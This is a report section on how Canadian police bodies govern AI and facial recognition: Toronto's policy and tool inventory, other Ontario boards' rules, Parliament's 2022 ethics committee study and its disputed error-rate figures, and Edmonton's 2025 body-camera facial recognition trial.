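### The policy in practice

The Toronto Police Service published a draft procedure with detailed rules for officers in November 2022 and asked for comments. *Artificial Intelligence*, the web page that lists its tools, still describes the procedure as under development.

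By January 2024 the force had finished identifying the AI it used, according to the Toronto Police Services Board's *Police Board to hold Hybrid Public meeting on January 11, 2024* (2024). The inventory has one High-risk tool, NEC's NeoFace Reveal, which searches mug shots. Two trained analysts may run it, and they review possible matches before passing any to an investigator, who must do further work. Police disclose the search for the purposes of the prosecution. Consistent disclosure would answer one of the 2020 report's concerns, that a face search could stay hidden from the defence.

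The inventory rates the force's fingerprint search as Low risk, although the search appears to meet the same test that makes facial recognition High risk under the policy. It compares prints from crime scenes with those of known offenders, and fingerprints are measurements of the body that can identify a person. Trained examiners and long experience may make the search safer in practice, but the policy makes no exception for older biometrics.

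The day before the board's January 2024 meeting, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario wrote to it about the mug-shot system (*Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy*, 2024). The Ontario Human Rights Commission also wrote, welcoming the inventory and drawing attention to the High-risk face search (*Approval of high-risk technologies under the Toronto Police Services Board's Policy*). The inventory gives no date for the pause or the board approval that the policy requires for an existing High-risk tool. The board's March 2025 agenda listed an audit of the facial recognition system for 2023 (Toronto Police Services Board, 2025).

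Toronto police say their facial recognition system speeds up investigations and has led to arrests in major crimes, including homicides. They said this in a 2019 Toronto Star story, which the privacy blogger Dissent (2019) quotes in *Toronto police have been using facial recognition technology*. They also stress that the database is tightly controlled and that a match is only a possible lead. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow tool. Without it, detectives might show a suspect's picture to colleagues or publish it, and people misidentify strangers too. But we can't tell from a list of arrests how often the software suggested the wrong person, or how many of the cases police would have solved anyway.

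### Other Ontario forces

With the January 2024 letter, the privacy commissioner sent Toronto's board an advance copy of new guidance for Ontario police on using facial recognition with mug-shot databases. Robertson and Khoo had written to the commissioner's office three years earlier, asking it to examine those databases. Their letter was at most one influence on the guidance, because the office had also helped write the national guidance on facial recognition. The new guidance covered how to run face searches, which fell well short of a moratorium.

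York and Peel police, which had been planning a shared system in 2020, adopted facial recognition later in 2024. Their boards were slower to write general rules for AI. The Peel Police Service Board held three public consultations between September and November 2025, which its *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* describes. The York Regional Police Service Board approved its *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* on February 18, 2026. The policy concentrates on tools with a moderate to high risk of disproportionately affecting some members of the community.

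Durham, east of Toronto, adopted a shorter policy that is stricter in some ways. The Durham Regional Police Board's *Policy Use of AI* (2024) requires the chief to get approval for any AI technology, not only the riskier kinds. It also bars police from using any that poses a serious risk of harm, bias or loss of privacy, though the scope of that ban depends largely on what the board considers serious.

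Thomasen and colleagues had said that Toronto's policy might influence others because it was the first in the country. At least one city, London, Ontario, drew on the work of the Toronto, York and Peel boards for its own policy, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*. The province had no framework, so each board was left to set the rules for its force.

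## Parliament's 2022 study and the Edmonton body-camera trial

Parliament can make rules for the RCMP and for the companies that sell facial recognition, while Toronto's board could make them only for Toronto. In December 2021, after the Clearview findings, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (the ethics committee) agreed unanimously to study the technology. It held nine meetings and heard 33 witnesses.

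### Khoo's testimony

Cynthia Khoo, who co-wrote the 2020 report, testified on March 21, 2022, the first day of the study. She told members that she was giving her own views, though she based them on her work at the Citizen Lab (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2022).

She began with the cases of Robert Williams, Nijeer Parks and Michael Oliver, three Black men in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition. Her first concern was that the same could happen in Canada, where discrimination already affects every stage of the criminal justice system. She asked for a judicial inquiry into how police reuse mug shot databases and other large collections of data.

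Her second concern applied even to software that made no errors. She added to the 2020 report's arguments about anonymity and protest by saying that even unbiased software would make it easier to stalk women. She repeated the call for a moratorium on police use until the technology meets the report's three conditions, which she said could mean "a complete ban in some cases". She was slightly more cautious in person than in her advance draft, which lacks the words "in some cases". The Lab published the draft in *Cynthia Khoo Delivers Testimony to the Standing Committee* (Khoo, 2022).

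Her third concern was secrecy, because the public learned about police use of the technology mainly from journalists, leaks and freedom of information requests. If police did adopt it, she wanted advance public notice and comment, impact assessments, consultation with marginalized groups and independent oversight, such as approval by a judge. Finally, she wanted contracts or laws to hold vendors to public standards of privacy and disclosure, since police could otherwise get from a company information the constitution bars them from collecting themselves.

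Greg Fergus, a Liberal MP, asked Khoo why the moratorium should cover only the police and not companies that scrape photos. Khoo said she had studied only criminal justice, but that there might be good arguments for a wider halt. René Villemure of the Bloc Québécois asked whether facial recognition meant the end of freedom, and she said that was probably too broad a claim. Carole Piovesan, a privacy lawyer on the same panel, wanted lawmakers to regulate the technology "with a scalpel, not an axe". Khoo agreed that the rules should be detailed, but thought police should stop using facial recognition while lawmakers worked them out.

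Damien Kurek, a Conservative, asked how to protect privacy when police hire companies. Khoo suggested that police could build their own tools, as a Saskatchewan lab had done, or refuse any vendor that would not waive trade secrets for an independent audit. The committee's report later said the Saskatchewan lab had built facial recognition. As far as the 2020 report found, the lab's project was instead a model to flag young people at risk of going missing.

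Another Conservative, James Bezan, asked how many Canadian forces used facial recognition. Besides forces named in the 2020 report, Khoo mentioned Edmonton's, which had signed a contract with NEC the month before.

### Where the error rates came from

Khoo told members that facial recognition was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people. She also said it misidentified more than one in three darker-skinned women but worked 99% of the time for white men. These figures come from two studies that measured different things.

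The first comes from tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in December 2019. In one-to-one checks, NIST found that software wrongly matched photos of two different people more often if they were Asian or African American than if they were white, often by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm. Khoo's figure is the top of that range. It is also a ratio, so the higher error rate can still be small. In one-to-many searches, which police mostly use, NIST found some algorithms with no detectable gap. But a US test on police photos is also relevant to Canada because it found the highest rates of false matches among Indigenous people.

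The other two figures come from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 tests of software that guesses gender, which the 2020 report had also treated as tests of identification. Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher who testified later that day, named the study and gave the exact error rates, 34.7% and 0.8%, but she also treated them as error rates for identification. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics then repeated both witnesses' figures in its 2022 report, *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence*.

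The software had also improved. Nestor Maslej, a Stanford researcher, told the committee that some leading algorithms had error rates of roughly 20% to 50% on certain NIST datasets in 2017. By 2021, none was above 3%, and the best were at 0.1%. But those rates measure how often the software fails to match two photos of the same person. Wrongful arrests start with the opposite error, matching photos of two different people, and a low rate of missed matches does not guarantee a low rate of false ones.

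So Khoo's figures are weak evidence of how often a Canadian police search would pick out the wrong person. This problem affects her second concern less, because that concern is about software that works.

### The dispute over a moratorium

Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association supported a moratorium but knew of no Canadian case where a mistaken face match had led to charges. She credited Canadian police with adopting the technology cautiously. That is a fair reason not to rely on American cases, although an accused person who never learns of a face search cannot report a mistaken match.

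Owen Larter, who worked on AI policy at Microsoft, said governments should regulate police use instead of spending time on a moratorium. Microsoft had stopped selling facial recognition to US police, but Larter said this did not extend to Canada because Canada, unlike the United States, had a federal privacy framework. This argument is unconvincing because the framework had not prevented RCMP officers from using Clearview.

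Colin Stairs of the Toronto police also opposed a moratorium, saying his force used the technology only in major cases. He compared a mug-shot search to a witness giving testimony and said it was "not a significant change". But a force would want the software because it can search 1.5 million photos, which no witness can do.

Daniel Therrien, the federal Privacy Commissioner, opposed a complete moratorium and thought police should be able to use facial recognition in compelling cases, such as serious crimes or missing children. He wanted a law to list those uses narrowly and prohibit others, which he regarded as a partial moratorium. Bezan had suggested to Khoo that the commissioner could order a pause, but Therrien said a pause would require legislation.

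Khoo and Therrien could have ended up supporting similar laws. Their main disagreement was over what police should do until one passed. Khoo wanted police to stop using facial recognition, while Therrien was prepared to let them continue under the commissioners' new guidance. Others wanted permanent limits. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union recommended banning government and police use, and Tamir Israel, a lawyer, recommended permanently banning police from using live facial recognition in public places.

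The RCMP inadvertently strengthened Khoo's case about secrecy. Chief Superintendent Gordon Sage had testified that the force was not using facial recognition, but in a letter that July, the RCMP told the committee that it used two tools with facial recognition, Spotlight and Traffic Jam. Both search open websites for victims of sexual exploitation and trafficking and for missing people at risk. The programme the force had set up in 2021 to review new technologies had not evaluated either tool.

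### The committee's report

The committee published its 19 recommendations in October 2022. The most important for the Citizen Lab was number 18, a federal moratorium on the use of facial recognition by federal police and Canadian industries. The committee said that a majority of witnesses had recommended a moratorium, but its footnote lists only 11 of the 33 witnesses, plus five written briefs. It appears to have meant a majority of those who took a position.

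The proposed moratorium also had two large exceptions. Police could use the technology "in confirmed consultation with" the Privacy Commissioner "or through judicial authorization". A judge can refuse authorization, but a force might be able to consult the commissioner and then ignore the advice. Khoo's moratorium would have lasted until police proved that the technology met three conditions, whereas under the committee's, consultation alone might have been enough.

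Several other recommendations dealt with problems that the Clearview affair had exposed:

- Amend the Privacy Act so that federal bodies must ensure that anyone who supplies them with personal information acts lawfully (1).
- Make public any acquisition of facial recognition or other algorithmic tools, including free trials (5).
- Define acceptable uses in law and ban others, including mass surveillance (11).
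- Require federal agencies to seek the Privacy Commissioner's advice and file an impact assessment before using facial recognition (12).
- Prohibit taking images of Canadians from the internet or public spaces to fill face databases (17).

The first of these would have settled the RCMP's argument with Therrien over whether police had to check how Clearview got its photos.

The wording of the recommendations gives some evidence of who influenced them. Recommendation 10 suggests "immediate and advance public notice and public comment", then consulting marginalized groups and having an independent body oversee police use, in almost the same words and order as Khoo's list. But the description of oversight in recommendation 18 comes from Therrien, as does much of the list of privacy protections in recommendation 19. None of the 19 recommendations calls for the judicial inquiry that Khoo had put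 first.

In *A Good Start* (2022), the Citizen Lab welcomed the report but pointed out two main weaknesses. The recommended moratorium covered only federal police, leaving out the provincial and city forces that were also using or considering the technology. The RCMP might even avoid it by working with a local force. The Lab acknowledged that a federal committee would naturally address federal police, and hoped that provinces and cities would adopt their own moratoriums. It also regretted that the recommendation covered only facial recognition, not other police algorithms.

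The other weakness was a national security exception to the public register of AI tools, the disclosure of purchases and the disclosure of bias in government systems. Federal courts had repeatedly criticized security agencies for not being candid with judges, so the Lab saw the exception as a loophole that could undo much of the promised transparency. Some exception is hard to avoid in a register meant to list every algorithmic tool that any entity in Canada uses. The committee also asked a separate body of parliamentarians who review national security to study and report on AI use in that area. But the Lab's objection is strong because the committee set no test for when secrecy was justified.

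The committee posted the federal government's formal reply on its *ETHI Committee Report* page. The main bill then before Parliament was C-27, introduced in June 2022. It would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules, let the Privacy Commissioner issue binding orders to companies and created Canada's first general AI law. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. There was still no federal moratorium at that point.

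C-27 would have done little to restrict police searches. Its privacy rules covered the private sector, and the committee noted that the duties in its AI law would not apply to government institutions. The bill could have put more pressure on a vendor like Clearview, but the RCMP would have remained under the Privacy Act.

### Face recognition on Edmonton's body cameras

The gap the Lab had identified in the moratorium mattered in Edmonton, Alberta's capital, which has its own police force. Under the NEC contract Khoo had mentioned, the Edmonton Police Service compares still images of suspects with mug shots. Investigators must send requests to a small group of trained technicians.

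In December 2025 the force began testing cameras worn by patrol officers that could recognize people on a watch list. The cameras came from Axon, the US company best known for the Taser. Axon had kept facial recognition out of its cameras since 2019, after its AI ethics board advised against it. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, now said the technology had become much more accurate and called the trial "early-stage field research", according to an Associated Press story published in the Daily Herald as *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

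Up to 50 officers took part from December 3, and the trial was due to last until the end of the month. The Edmonton Police Service explained in *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) that whenever an officer's camera was actively recording, the software automatically compared faces in the footage with police mug shots. The software ran in "Silent Mode", so officers received no alerts on the street. Specially trained officers reviewed possible matches later. The force said it would delete the still images used for matching once the test ended, but keep the original video under its normal rules.

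Reports differ on the size of the watch list because there were two lists. One had 6,341 people whom police had flagged with cautions such as "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous" or "escape risk". The other had 724 people wanted on at least one serious criminal warrant. The Record's *Canadian police department trials facial recognition body cameras* mentions only the first number, while other reports give the total as about 7,000. "High-risk offender" was only one of the caution categories, though some reports use it for all of these people. Police said the cautions came from "previous interactions", which need not mean convictions.

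The police's main purpose was safety. In future, officers could receive an alert that a dangerous person was nearby and that they should call for help. The Record reported that the police also hoped to arrest more people with outstanding warrants. These purposes need separate justifications, because a system to protect officers during a call would not have to look for everyone with a warrant.

Kurt Martin, the acting superintendent in charge, said officers would use the active recording mode during investigations and calls, not while walking through a crowd. This makes the trial narrower than a fixed camera that scans everyone on a street. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* describes it as "operator-initiated" facial recognition. The term is only partly accurate, since the officer chose to start recording but not whose face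 to search. The software also had to check the faces of victims, witnesses and bystanders to find someone on the list.

A long watch list makes false alerts more likely. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different faces. Against a list of 7,065 people, it would produce about seven false alerts for every 1,000 people who are not on the list. If the false match rate were ten times higher for one group, as NIST found it could be with some software, that group would get about 68 per 1,000. These error rates are invented, but they show why small differences between groups matter on patrol, where an officer might have seconds to decide whether a stranger is armed. Temitope Oriola, a criminologist at the University of Alberta, told the Associated Press that Edmonton police had a sometimes "frosty" relationship with Black and Indigenous residents.

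Axon said that a person must review every match. It also acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle affect all such systems and can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Human review helps but is not enough. Rob Jenkins, a psychologist, had told the ethics committee that people can catch egregious errors but also make their own mistakes when comparing faces. Israel had warned the committee that reviewers tend to trust the computer's answer. Edmonton's reviewers could take their time at the station, unlike a patrol officer responding to a live alert.

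### What came out in April 2026

Axon had declined to name the supplier of the recognition software. In April 2026, CBC News reported, based on documents and emails, that it was the Israeli company Corsight AI. Biometric Update noted that Essex Police in England had temporarily stopped using Corsight's live facial recognition after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. Corsight had also earned a mark of trust from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment, so the pause in Essex is not evidence of bias in Edmonton.

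The records also showed that a "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, about a quarter of the planned trial. Police asked for three more weeks in January, but it is unclear whether they got them. According to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), the records raised privacy concerns about wording that could allow sensitive data to be shared.

Kate Robertson, by then a senior research associate at the Citizen Lab, told CBC that the trial had no legal basis and called it "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had seen in Canada. The Lab reposted her remarks in *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). Her description seems too strong for the silent trial, since officers received no alerts and so could not stop anyone on the spot because of one. It is much easier to defend as a description of the system being tested, which could let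 ordinary patrol officers identify strangers as they met them.

Ben Henderson chaired the Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, and disagreed with Robertson about the law. He said the commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objections because it was only a proof of concept, meant to collect data for further assessment. In its privacy impact assessment, the force recognized that the Charter limits the collection of biometrics, but it believed strict controls would make the cameras lawful.

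Henderson's reason explains why the trial might do little harm, but not what gave police the authority to run it. A test on real people still collects their data. The federal law on mug shots helps to justify the photos on the watch list, but it is harder to see how it covers the faces of passers-by. Robertson's objection is strongest there.

Police also disagreed with Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, over whether they could start the trial when they did. McLeod's office received the impact assessment on the afternoon of December 2, the day police announced the trial and the day before it began. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes an Edmonton Journal report in which the office told the newspaper that its review might not be finished until the trial was over.

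Police said that they had to submit the assessment but did not need McLeod's approval. "There is no exception in the act for pilots," McLeod told CBC, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Her answer is convincing on whether privacy law applied to the trial, but it does not by itself prove that she could veto it. Even if police were right about the veto, sending the assessment the day before left McLeod no realistic chance to change the plan. The ethics committee's "confirmed consultation" could also have come too late to change the plan.

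Barry Friedman, a law professor who used to chair Axon's ethics board, objected to a police force and a vendor starting a pilot without rigorous scientific testing or a debate among elected officials, though he did not oppose pilots in principle. He wanted Axon to publish its own evaluations.

In mid-April 2026, McLeod's office was still reviewing the project. Henderson said he expected police to report on the trial before they took any further action.
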